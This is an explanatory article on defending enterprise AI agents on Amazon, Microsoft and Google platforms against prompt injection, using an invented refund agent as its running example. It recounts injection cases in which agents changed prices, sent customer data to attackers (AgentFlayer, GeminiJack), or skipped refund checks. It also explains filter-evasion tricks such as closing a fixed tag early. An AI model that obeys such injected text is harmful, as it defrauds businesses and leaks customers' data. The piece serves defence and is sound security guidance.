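# Prompt-injection defences and tool-use safeguards on managed enterprise AI platforms

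## How an enterprise agent works and how prompt injection reaches it

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. If the model is a chatbot that only produces text, the damage is usually a wrong or embarrassing answer. But companies now connect models to their records and software and let them act. Such a system is called an agent, a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and seeing their results until the task is done. In a June 2026 post on tampered agent tools, Microsoft's security researchers explained that prompt injection slants a summariser's summary but makes an agent take action.

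Many companies build their agents on a managed platform, a cloud service where the provider runs the models and much of the surrounding infrastructure while the customer supplies instructions, documents and permissions. The main ones are Amazon Bedrock with AgentCore, Microsoft Foundry, and Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI). The customer still bears some of the risk. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the customer responsible for deciding which data and applications an agent may reach and when a person must approve its actions.

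### The agent loop

The example from here on is an invented agent that answers customer emails for an online shop. It can search the order database and the shop's policy documents, issue refunds and send replies. In routine cases, no employee looks at the email first.

Suppose a customer emails a shop to say that a kettle arrived broken. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles an input. It starts with the system instructions, which describe the job and the shop's conditions for a refund. Descriptions of the available tools come next, followed by the email, which takes the place of a user's typed request. The model reads all of this and writes the next piece of text. If it needs to look up the order, that text is a tool call, a structured request to run a function, in this case a database search for the customer's address. The harness, not the model, runs the function,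 adds the result to the end of the input and sends the whole input back to the model.

On the second pass, the model's input includes the order, and the model may request the shop's rules on breakages. This step, called retrieval, searches a document store and adds the passages found to the model's input. The model writes a tool call to issue the refund on the third pass and another to send the reply on the fourth. The loop ends when the model has no more calls to make. Each choice depends on all the input accumulated so far, so a sentence that enters on the first pass can still affect the fourth.

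Agents commonly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). MCP is a shared format in which a server offers an agent data, prompt templates and functions to run, so a company can add a tool without writing a special connector. But the model reads each tool's description as part of its input, so whoever maintains the server can change what the agent does by editing that description.

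### Why the model confuses data with instructions

The model receives everything in the loop as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The harness tags each part of the sequence as system instructions, user input or tool output. Developers train models to prioritise system instructions over the user's, and to use tool output as information but never follow instructions in it. But the tags are also tokens in the same sequence, and the model's architecture doesn't force it to follow this ranking, so the safeguard depends on training.

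Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that role tags only weakly determine which role a model internally assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to predict the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the tags' effect. They then relabelled real user messages as tool output and ran the classifier on four open models. If the tags had determined the role, the classifier should have identified the messages as tool output. Instead, it gave a probability of 76 to 88% that the text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. A command in a web page or an email can register inside the model much as a user's command would, because it sounds like one.

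Attacks succeed more often when this confusion is greater. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) was 2% for the text the classifier scored as least like user text and 70% for the text it scored as most like it. In a separate test on harmful chat requests, Ye and colleagues used another model to reword each of their attacks, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

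The classifiers ran only on models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may be better at telling sources apart. In one of the agent tests, standard injections also succeeded only 0 to 2% of the time against every model but one. A less familiar kind of attack succeeded 56 to 70% of the time on the same models. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because models have memorised what common attacks look like without learning to track where text comes from. If so, a good score against known attacks is poor evidence that a model will resist new ones.

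There is also an attempt at a proof. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider the best possible detector, which looks at one of the model's internal representations and guesses whether trusted or untrusted text produced it. If both kinds are equally common, its error rate is

$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{trusted}},\, P_{\text{untrusted}})\bigr)$$

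where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. The error reaches zero only if there is no overlap. At the model's entrance overlap is certain, since the word "refund" gets the same vector in the shop's instructions as in a stranger's email. Deeper in, where the model has mixed each word with its context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. The measurements by Ye and colleagues are probably better support for that assumption than anything in the proof.

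The theorem rules out a guarantee but does not estimate how often attacks will work. For someone building an agent, it matters more that the theorem does not cover systems in which something outside the model decides whether a tool call goes ahead.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the malicious instructions. The security company Tenable (2025) did this to a travel-booking agent it had built on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and the agent changed a price from $1,000 to $0.

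In indirect injection, the injected text arrives in content that the agent reads, so the attacker needs no access to the agent. Researchers had assumed that the attacker was the user until Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed attacks on Bing's chat assistant and on test applications that they had built on GPT-4, and found that instructions on a web page worked even when human visitors could not see them. They also named email as a delivery route and foresaw attacks on assistants that read and send mail and hold personal data. Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that by August 2026 criminals were developing tools for indirect injection.

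Untrusted content is any text that an outsider could have written or altered, including emails, web pages, shared documents and tool results. Customers' emails to the refund agent are untrusted content, so an injection in one of them is indirect. But these emails are also the requests the agent is meant to handle, so the shop cannot simply tell the model to ignore whatever an email asks for.

Jailbreaking, unlike prompt injection, is an attempt to get a model past its own safety training, for instance to obtain a dangerous recipe. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", has complained for years that people confuse the two. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) says that developers who make this mistake dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor that doesn't concern them. Safety training does little to protect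 the shop, because a refund is an innocent thing to ask for, and whether the request is wrong depends on who made it and for which order.

Vendors' usage varies as well. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* keeps the term for instructions from a third party, which leaves direct injection out.

### Why the problem may be permanent

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on websites. Programs use SQL to query databases. If a site pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the visitor can type something that the database executes as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

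In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has a similar cure. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so there is no such separation to enforce. Filters, special training and markers around untrusted text are all attempts to add one. The post concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

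David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a component that someone without authority can trick into using its authority for them. The designer should assume that an attacker can do whatever the model's tools can do, and should limit those tools with ordinary code outside the model. The post also passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose information it is processing. For the shop, this is a much better rule than ignoring the email. The agent may do for a customer only what that customer is entitled to ask. Where the remaining risk is too great, the NCSC advises that a language model may be the wrong tool.

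OpenAI took a similar view that month, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams on the web (quoted in Fortune, 2025). These are expert forecasts about current models, and a different architecture could overturn them. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes one that rotates data vectors so that they differ from instruction vectors from the start. This improved separation even without dedicated safety training, but it only makes errors less likely and does not give the guarantee that a parameterised query does. Companies deploying agents today still have to design for models that can be fooled.

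### What an attacker needs

Not every injection does harm. Willison gives three conditions for data theft: the agent can access private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can send data out. An agent that meets all three is vulnerable to exfiltration, the transfer of private data to an attacker, and removing any one condition prevents it. The refund agent meets all three through its order database, its inbox and its replies.

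*AgentFlayer*, by the security company Zenity Labs, describes a very similar agent that the consulting firm McKinsey built on Copilot Studio for customer service. It watches an inbox, looks up the customer's history and emails the right consultant. Zenity built a replica for a demonstration. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), an email containing an injection was enough to make the replica send customer data back to the attacker. Microsoft has since patched the issue. Willison observes that vendors usually fix such cases by blocking the specific route the data took, which does not protect customers who then combine tools in a new way that lets data out by other routes.

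The three conditions describe data theft, so they do not cover a false refund. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens them. Under this rule, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session: (1) it processes untrustworthy inputs, (2) it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and (3) it can change state or communicate externally. Changing state includes refunds, deletions and bookings. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected that untrusted input plus the power to change things is already harmful, even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that any sensitive system counts under the second property. On that reading, a payment system counts too, so the refund agent has all three properties even if it has no access to customer records.

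Meta describes remedies for an email assistant that work poorly for a shop's agent. A shop cannot accept mail only from trusted senders, because its senders are customers. If it cuts the agent off from sensitive systems, the agent cannot issue refunds. The remaining options are to restrict what the agent can do and send, or to have a person approve its actions and messages.

### One email through the refund agent

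Someone with a small, genuine order emails the shop about a late parcel. The email also contains text meant to make the agent refund another customer's expensive order to the attacker's card and include other customers' details in the reply. A defence could act at each of these points.

1. The email arrives. An injection filter, a classifier trained to detect prompt injection, can check it before the model reads it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) warns that well-developed attacks now resemble social engineering and usually get past such checks, since spotting them is about as hard as spotting a lie.
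2. The harness adds the email to the input. It can mark the text as data, which makes the model less likely to obey it. It can also attach a label recording that an outsider wrote it, for later checks to use even if the model is fooled.
3. The model searches orders and policy documents. If the search returns only the sender's own orders, other customers' details never enter the input. This step is also a second way in, because anyone able to edit a policy document or an order note could have planted instructions there.
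4. The model writes the refund call. A gateway, a service between agent and tools through which tool calls pass, can refuse it under a policy rule, for example that money goes back only to the card that paid.
5. If the sum is large, the harness can hold the call until a second model or an employee approves it.
6. The model writes the reply. Ordinary code can fix the recipient and remove links or images that might carry data out.
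7. The logs remain. Attackers usually need several tries, so a run of refused tool calls can be an early sign of one at work.

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (2025) calls a defence probabilistic if it makes an attack less likely and deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack fails. The filter, the markers and the second model are probabilistic. The restricted search, the card rule and the fixed recipient are deterministic, provided the shop has written them correctly. Together, these three prevent the attacker from achieving either aim, even if the model follows all of the attacker's instructions.

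Checks on who placed the order, which card receives the refund and how large the refund is would not stop a more modest attacker. This customer requests a small refund to the correct card for their own undamaged kettle, and adds text to the email that makes the model skip the photograph the shop normally requires. If only the system instructions require the photograph, the injection removes that requirement, and the shop can lose up to its refund limit on each such email.

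## What the platforms supply and what they leave to the customer

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell the parts needed to defend an agent like the shop's, from filters that look for injections to gateways that can block a refund. Most do nothing until the customer sets them up, and some cover less than their names suggest.

### How these defences became standard

The earliest defences were filters for chatbots. Microsoft released a jailbreak detector in November 2023. On 28 March 2024 it renamed the detector Prompt Shields and added a filter for instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages. Zarfati (2024), in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*, announced both as a preview, which customers can try before general release. Microsoft has since taken Prompt Shields out of preview. Google's equivalent, Model Armor, was blocking prompts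 to Gemini models by March 2025, going by the date on a sample response in Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*.

Controls on what an agent does came later. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), made AgentCore generally available in October 2025, previewed AgentCore Policy that December, and made Policy generally available on 3 March 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that Policy keeps rules outside the agent's code and checks each tool request against them. On 17 June, AWS began letting customers run its text filters, Bedrock Guardrails, at the same checkpoint (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). Hemrajani's *What's new in IAM* describes a similar gateway that Google introduced at its 2026 Next conference.

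AWS closed Bedrock Agents, its previous agent service, to new accounts on 30 July 2026, according to the developer blog Barking Iguana. Advice from before 2026 may therefore be about an older product.

### The components in December 2026

A guardrail is a configurable check that the platform runs on inputs, outputs or tool calls. An agent identity is the agent's own account, which lets an administrator grant the agent permissions and trace its actions. In the table, "off" means the customer must create, connect or enable the component.

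The table's Amazon entries come mostly from AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* and *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*. Google's release stages are those it announced at the Next conference. The table gives stages and charges only where the providers' documentation on agents and guardrails makes them clear.

| Component | Amazon Bedrock and AgentCore | Microsoft Foundry | Google Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform |
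|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Managed Knowledge Base: off; generally available since June 2026; separate charge | Azure AI Search or SharePoint, connected as tools: off; separate charge for Azure AI Search | Managed search over company documents: off |
| Injection filter | Prompt-attack filter in Bedrock Guardrails: off; generally available; charge by amount of text | Prompt Shields: on for direct attacks, off for indirect ones; generally available for models, preview for agents | Model Armor: off; reports without blocking when first enabled for a project |
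| Tool gateway | AgentCore Gateway: off; generally available; charge per call | Scans of tool calls and results within Foundry Agent Service: off; preview | Agent Gateway: off; identity checks at the gateway in preview |
| Policy rules | AgentCore Policy: off until attached to a gateway; generally available since March 2026; charge per decision | Guardrail policies, which set minimum filters and not rules for tool calls: off | Allow and deny policies per agent: off; generally available. Finer rules on operations and conditions: "coming soon" |
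| Agent identity | AgentCore Identity: generally available; no extra charge through AgentCore's runtime or gateway | Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Agent Identity: automatic; generally available for Agent Runtime, preview for the wider platform |
| Evaluation | AgentCore Evaluations: off; generally available since March 2026, with dataset runs in preview; charge per task, plus model use | Foundry evaluations: off | Evaluation service: off |
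| Logging | AgentCore Observability: customer enables it for each resource; charge through Amazon's CloudWatch | Auditing through Microsoft Purview: customer sets it up | Cloud Logging: customer must enable it to see Model Armor's results |

On Amazon, fixed rules cost much less than filters. *AgentCore Gateway + Policy の料金を整理する*, by the Japanese AWS partner Serverworks, gives the March 2026 prices as $5 per million tool calls through the gateway and $25 per million policy decisions. If the shop handles 100,000 emails a month and each leads to four tool calls, it pays about $12 a month for both. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* for its European Sovereign Cloud lists the basic content filters at about €0.26 per 1,000 text units (up to 1,000 characters each). Screening ten units per email would cost about €260 a month, and neither sum is large compared with a few false refunds.

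Screening also adds delay, which Microsoft estimates at 50 to 100 milliseconds for each point where a guardrail runs. If the shop screens everything, an email that leads to four tool calls has ten such points: the email, the four calls, their four results and the reply. Together they would add half a second to a second, which hardly matters for email but might for a voice agent.

### Which attacks and which text the filters cover

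Only Microsoft runs an injection filter by default, and it covers direct attacks, which are in the user's prompt, but not indirect attacks, which are in documents. The filters for the two kinds of attack detect different things. Zarfati explains that direct attacks tend to use recognisable language, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, while an indirect attack can be any command that is out of place. For example, a polite request to forward some emails is harmless if the user types it but is an attack if it appears in a message from a stranger.

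Because the refund agent takes customers' emails as user requests, the default filter would probably let a plainly worded injection through.

To get the other filter, the developer has to add a control for indirect attacks and put the email between markers that identify it as a document. In its configuration guide, Microsoft also tells developers to use the February 2024 version of its programming interface in production, but says that detecting indirect attacks requires the April 2024 preview or later. A developer who uses the recommended version therefore doesn't get this detection.

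Amazon Bedrock customers can also leave prompts unchecked for injections by mistake. A guardrail applies only to model calls that name it, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. In calls through the InvokeModel interface, customers must also put tags around the text they want checked for injections. AWS warns in *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* that without tags, the prompt-attack filter checks nothing, although the guardrail's other filters check the whole prompt. The Converse interface uses a separate field for the same purpose.

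Adding tags creates a different gap because the filters then check only the text inside them. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* suggests that developers can save money by leaving search results from trusted sources untagged. For the shop, that would mean leaving its policy documents and order notes unchecked, though an attacker may have planted instructions in them. AWS also recommends giving the tag a new random ending on every request. If the tag never changes, an attacker can close it early and put the injection after it, outside the filtered text.

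### Tools, files, languages and outages

A filter attached to a model checks only the model's input and output. AWS points out in *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* that nothing then checks the values in a tool call between the model's decision and the tool's execution. Tool results can also influence the agent before any filter has checked them, and one agent can pass bad data to another. AWS's remedy is for the customer to add code to the agent that runs checks before the model reads a request, before a tool runs and after it returns.

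Since June, customers have been able to run these checks at the gateway instead. This option launched in five of Amazon's regions, while Policy itself had launched in thirteen. For some kinds of connection, customers also have to give the gateway a description of the tool's interface before guardrails can apply.

Foundry can also scan tool calls and results, but this feature is still in preview and available only for agents built in Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service. The tool must also support the scan. As of April 2026, Microsoft's list of supported tools had eight entries, including Azure AI Search, Azure Functions and SharePoint, but not MCP servers. A customer can add a control for tool results to an agent that uses an unsupported tool, but the control has no effect on that tool.

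A Foundry agent with no guardrail of its own inherits the model's, but a guardrail assigned to the agent replaces the model's entirely. If the shop's security team has set up strict filters on the model and a developer gives the agent a guardrail with only one control, the agent loses most of those filters.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about spotlighting, a technique that re-encodes a document so that the model trusts it less. Microsoft limits spotlighting to models called through the Chat Completions interface, and its guardrail overview marks it as unsupported for agents. But Microsoft also says the guided set-up, a questionnaire that proposes controls for an agent, turns spotlighting on if the agent calls external tools. A customer could easily finish the questionnaire believing it has a protection that isn't working.

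Google documents Model Armor's built-in protection of Gemini models only for the generateContent method, so a developer who calls the model another way should not assume the protection applies. This integration also doesn't screen PDFs or other uploaded files. Customers will attach receipts and photographs to their complaints, so the shop would have to send those files to Model Armor separately.

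Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for employees, could also be confused with the agent platform because it has a similar name and its own connection to Model Armor. That connection does handle PDFs and images that users upload to the assistant. But according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise*, it doesn't screen custom agents that the company has built with Google's development kit or connected from elsewhere, which would include the refund agent.

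Language coverage is harder to establish. Microsoft trained and tested its filters for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm on eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that quality may vary in others. The list doesn't cover Prompt Shields, the injection filter, so customers can infer little from it about how well Prompt Shields would handle an email in Polish. In Model Armor, multi-language detection is a configuration setting. A company with customers in several countries should test in each of those customers' languages.

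Finally, if the Model Armor filter is unreachable, returns an error or doesn't exist in the region that handles the request, Google's platform processes the request without screening it. This keeps the agent working during an outage, which may be the right choice for a chatbot, but it is a good reason not to rely on the filter alone for an agent that pays out money.

### Project-wide floors and single requests

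Google offers two ways to apply Model Armor to Gemini calls. A template is a named set of filter settings that a developer attaches to one request. A floor setting applies to every generateContent call in a project, whether or not the developer knows about Model Armor. The floor setting is the better starting point for most companies because developers don't have to remember to apply it.

Enabling a Model Armor floor setting with Google's standard command puts it in inspect-only mode. Model Armor then records the injections it detects but lets them through until an administrator changes the mode to inspect and block. A customer who skips this step could have months of logged attacks that all reached the model.

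The word "floor" is also somewhat misleading, because a template sent with a request overrides the floor setting even if the template's filter is weaker. The security team therefore has to control which templates developers can create and use. A request that specifies both a template and the platform's older safety filters fails with an error. If there is no template, floor setting or safety filter, the model's own training is the only protection.

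Microsoft and Amazon both let customers set minimum safeguards. Microsoft administrators can write guardrail policies that require certain controls, and AWS customers can use access rules to refuse any model call in the account that lacks a guardrail. On Foundry, though, a developer can still override a model's guardrail by naming a different one in a request.

### What the providers expect of the customer

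None of the three providers claims that these parts make an agent secure. AWS expects an agent to have narrow system instructions, validated business logic and access only to the tools it needs before customers add AWS's tool checks. In its guidance on input validation, AWS asks customers to clean inputs in their own application as well as using guardrails, and to run automated tests of the agent with harmful and valid prompts. Microsoft tells customers to attack their own configuration, start with strict settings and measure again after every change.

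In Gemini Enterprise, a security administrator creates the screening template and the product's administrator applies it. If either assumes the other has finished the job, no screening takes place.

The terms matter most for previews. Microsoft offers the guided set-up as a preview, without a service-level agreement (a contractual promise of reliability), and recommends against using it for production workloads. Its agent guardrails are also in preview, so a Foundry customer who wants the platform to scan tool results has to rely on a preview or build their own scan.

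Under Google's terms for Gemini Enterprise, using the assistant with Model Armor, a security product, provides only the compliance certifications that both hold. Adding Model Armor can therefore leave a company with fewer certifications than it had before. Queries that Model Armor blocks don't count as failures under the service-level agreement, so the agreement doesn't protect customers against false alarms.

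Application platforms such as Salesforce's Agentforce and ServiceNow run agents inside the software that already holds a company's customer records or support tickets. The customer has less to connect, and the vendor makes more of the choices. The prompt-injection filter may still come from a large cloud provider. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, has a gateway policy called *A2A v1 Azure Content Guardrails Policy* that sends traffic between agents to Microsoft's Prompt Shields. If Microsoft's service doesn't respond, the gateway either refuses the request or lets it through unchecked, depending on a setting. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer managed agent services, where the model's developer runs the agent loop too. This relieves the customer of little, since OpenAI still leaves decisions about access and approval to the customer.

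### Switches to set for the refund agent

On a new account, Amazon and Google apply no injection filter to the refund agent, and Microsoft applies only its filter for direct attacks. No platform has the shop's refund rules built in. The shop should work through these settings before the agent answers its first customer.

1. Create a guardrail with an injection filter and attach it. On Amazon, every model call must name the guardrail. On Microsoft, add the control for indirect attacks and assign the guardrail to the agent. On Google, enable the floor setting for the project.
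2. Set the filter to block. Amazon's alternative is "detect", which takes no action, and Google's floor setting starts in inspect-only mode. Microsoft's controls for agents always block.
3. Mark the email as text to check, with tags and a fresh random ending on Amazon's InvokeModel or with document markers on Microsoft's Chat Completions.
4. Cover what the tools return, including order notes and policy documents. On Amazon, turn on guardrails at the gateway or add the checks to the agent's code. On Microsoft, add the control for tool results and confirm that each tool supports it. On Google, route the agent's traffic through Agent Gateway with Model Armor enabled there.
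5. Send attachments for screening separately if the filter doesn't read them.
6. Write the refund rules and put them where the model can't change them. On Amazon, this means creating a policy engine and attaching it to the gateway that leads to the refund tool. On Microsoft and Google, the rule that money returns only to the card that paid is probably best placed in the refund function itself, since Microsoft's guardrails look for risky text and Google's finer rules were still to come.
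7. Close the ways around the gateway. The refund tool should refuse calls from anywhere else. AgentCore can also make the agent itself accept requests only from the gateway, but the customer has to configure this.
8. List the agent's tools explicitly. Amazon's managed harness has built-in tools for web retrieval and file access, and AWS says that its defaults can change. The refund agent needs neither, and web access would give stolen data another way out.
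9. Turn on logging for the gateway as well as the agent, and for the filter's decisions.
10. Send a harmless test injection through the real inbox and put another in a test policy document. They take different routes into the model, so a block on one doesn't show that the other is covered. Google's response names Model Armor as the reason for a block, and Microsoft's names the content filter.

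## Connecting company documents without letting them give orders

The refund agent reads the customer's email and whatever its searches return, such as the shop's rules on breakages or notes on an earlier order. The shop connected these sources itself, so its developers may think of them as the shop's own words, even though outsiders can write to some of them.

### How managed retrieval works

A retrieval service prepares the documents before anyone asks a question. AWS's *Turning data into a knowledge base* describes the steps on Bedrock. The service extracts the text of each document and splits it into chunks, whose length the customer can set. An embedding model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. The service stores these lists in an index. When the agent searches, the service converts the query in the same way and finds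 the chunks whose numbers are closest.

Splitting documents into chunks can separate a sentence from the evidence of who wrote it. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a long order note, a chunk from the middle may reach the model without the words "customer writes" that introduced the complaint. The index is also a copy of the documents, so if staff delete a planted sentence from the original, the agent can keep retrieving it until the next sync.

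The last step is to put the passages into the prompt. Bedrock has one interface that does this and returns an answer, and another, Retrieve, that only fetches the passages (AWS's *Knowledge bases for Amazon Bedrock* covers both). Retrieve takes developers more work, but it lets their code inspect and label each passage before the model reads it.

Microsoft's Azure AI Search can add a planning step, in which a language model reads the query and the conversation so far and writes several narrower searches. The service runs them in parallel, ranks the results again and merges the best. This helps with complicated questions, but it also lets the text of a customer's email influence what the service looks for. At the "minimal" setting, the service skips the planning model and sends the query as it stands. The email can still influence the search, because the agent's own model has also read it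 and writes the query.

Google's managed retrieval for agents is called Agent Search. Gemini Enterprise, the employee assistant, has its own connections to company data, which let the customer either copy a source into an index or query it live. *Gemini Enterprise*, a configuration guide on Google's developer forum, describes live search as slower but always current. Current results matter for security because a deleted passage disappears from them at once.

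### Which sources to admit and who can write to them

The shop should ask who can add text to each source. A policy folder that two managers edit is very different from a shared mailbox, which accepts text from anyone who knows the address.

The platforms make it easy to connect both. Amazon's managed service has six built-in connectors, including a web crawler, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base is now generally available* (2026). Microsoft's *Foundry IQ* (2026) announced previews that let an agent also search emails, meetings, Teams messages and anything an MCP server supplies. Each added source gives the agent more information but also lets more people put text in front of its model.

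Restricting file types doesn't help much. Microsoft points out that a plain text file can carry an injection, with no special format or encoding. Pictures can too, and Microsoft is previewing a feature that converts diagrams and scanned images into text for the index. Words in a customer's photograph could then appear in search results like any other text.

The order database needs separate treatment. Bedrock can connect to a database and translate questions into SQL. AWS's example is a request for the five customers who spend the most. A manager might want that information, but an agent that answers strangers' emails should not be able to get it. The shop would do better to write a fixed lookup that takes one order number and returns one order.

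### Searching with the asking user's permissions

An access control list records which people and groups may read a file. All three providers can store these lists with the documents and use them to filter search results.

Amazon's managed service filters results against the access control lists it copied at the last sync. For SharePoint, OneDrive, Google Drive and Confluence, it then checks with the source whether the user still has access. If a check fails because of an error, the service withholds the document. AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement* nevertheless warns that the filter is "not a security boundary", because the service accepts the email address the application sends and doesn't verify the user's identity.

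This is a risk for the refund agent because the shop identifies customers mainly by their email address, which a sender can forge. If the shop passes that address to the search without checking it, a forger could bring another customer's notes into the model's input. With a fixed recipient, the reply would go to the real customer, but the agent would still have acted on that customer's records at a stranger's request. The shop needs some proof of identity first, such as a login on its website.

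The filter also covers only the sources for which someone has enabled it. According to AWS's *ACL-aware retrieval on managed knowledge bases*, a search that doesn't specify a user returns nothing from protected sources but returns normal results from unprotected ones in the same knowledge base. The web crawler can't use the filter because web pages have no access lists to copy.

On Microsoft's platform, much of this is still in preview. Foundry's knowledge bases became generally available in June 2026, but Microsoft kept document-level permissions in preview for files in Azure's Blob Storage and OneLake. The search service identifies each user from a token in the request's header. In the preview, Foundry Agent Service can't change that header between requests, so every user of an agent would search under the same identity. Microsoft tells customers who need per-user permissions to call the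 model through the Responses API instead.

Code written for two preview versions from 2025 is also worth checking, because an application that used a service key and left out the user's token got every document back. According to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*, this was fixed in November 2025, and a request without a token now returns only public documents. The service may still not enforce access-list entries beyond the first 1,000 for a SharePoint file, or the first 32 for a file in Azure's data lake.

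Gemini Enterprise customers can turn on access control only when they create the data store, according to Google Cloud's *Configure identity provider*. A team that builds a prototype without it has to rebuild the store to add it before launch. According to Google Cloud's *Configure access controls for custom data sources*, customers who keep files in Google's Cloud Storage upload a list of permitted readers with each document.

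### Keeping track of where a passage came from

Each retrieved passage should carry a record of its source, so that code can treat a manager's rule differently from a customer's remark. The platforms do part of this. Azure AI Search can optionally return references with its results. The citation for a file in Blob Storage links to the original document, but for an existing search index Microsoft falls back to the address of the whole knowledge base, so an investigator can't use it to find which document the misleading text came from.

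Microsoft also suggests instructing the agent to cite its sources. But the model writes those citations, and if it is following an attacker's instructions, it can omit one or name the wrong document. References taken directly from the search service are more reliable. Microsoft recommends giving the agent verbatim passages instead of a summary. This makes it easier to keep each passage linked to its source, but it also delivers any sentence an attacker has planted word for word.

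None of this records whether a source is trustworthy. Microsoft's sensitivity labels mark how secret a document is, and Microsoft uses them to decide who may see it. They don't show whether the text came from inside the company, and even a confidential file can contain text written by an outsider.

The customer therefore has to add the trust level, for instance as a metadata field that says whether staff, a supplier or a customer wrote the document. Bedrock searches can filter on such fields. An AWS architecture post about separating departments describes how to keep the choice of filter in access rules outside the application's code. The same method could restrict a search for refund rules to staff-written documents. Code has to apply the filter, because Ye and colleagues' experiments with role tags suggest that only telling the model a passage is untrusted is weak protection. Carrying the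 label forward to later tool calls requires a further mechanism.

### Why permission checks don't stop injection

A permission check determines whether a person may read a document, but whether the document is safe for a model to read depends on who wrote it. An attacker who wants an employee's assistant to retrieve a malicious file can share the file with the employee, and the check will pass because the employee has access.

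GeminiJack was a flaw that the security company Noma Security found in Google's Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search. An attacker only had to get one item into a company's connected sources, by sharing a document or sending a calendar invitation or an email. The attacker needed no password, and nobody had to click on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, the attack began when an employee ran an ordinary search that retrieved the planted item. Gemini treated the item's hidden text as instructions, searched the company's data for sensitive terms and put the results into the address of an image, which the employee's browser then requested from the attacker's server.

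The attack put at risk anything the assistant could search, including Gmail, Calendar and Docs. No step in the attack required Gemini to break a permission. The company had connected those sources so that the assistant could search them all at once, which made a single planted document valuable to an attacker.

Noma found the flaw in June 2025 and reported it the same day. Google confirmed receipt in August, and Noma published its account on 8 December, after the fix. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) lists it as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported actual harm. Google changed how Vertex AI Search and Gemini Enterprise work with their retrieval and indexing systems, and separated the two products so that they no longer share the same model-driven workflows. The separation makes a flaw in one product less likely to expose the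 other, but it doesn't by itself stop a model from following instructions in a retrieved document. Noma's researchers expect more attacks of this kind.

### Poisoned documents and groundedness checks

Planted text can do harm just by being false, even if it contains no command. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested how much false text an attacker would need. They chose a wrong answer to each question in a set, then added five false texts per question to collections of millions of documents. Models that answered from the search results gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time.

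The collection's size gave little protection because a search gives the model only the few passages closest to the question, and the planted texts were written to match it closely. The attacker had to know the question in advance. That is a real limitation when attacking a general assistant, but less of one when attacking a shop, which can expect hundreds of emails asking much the same thing about broken goods. The experiment measured wrong answers, not wrongful tool calls, so the 90% figure does not predict the rate of false refunds.

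A groundedness check would not catch this, because it treats the retrieved passages as true. It compares the model's answer with those passages and flags statements they don't support, which helps catch statements the model has made up. But suppose someone has added a line to the breakages policy saying that customers no longer need to send a photograph. An agent that repeats this to a customer would pass the check. If the agent instead ignored the line and asked for a photograph, as its system instructions require, a strict check might flag the correct reply as unsupported.

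The check would probably have done no better against GeminiJack, because the stolen text came from genuine company documents and so matched its sources. It also runs on what the agent writes, by which time the agent may already have issued a refund. Injection filters can screen retrieved text for commands, but a false policy statement can be worded just like a genuine one.

### Two stores for the refund agent

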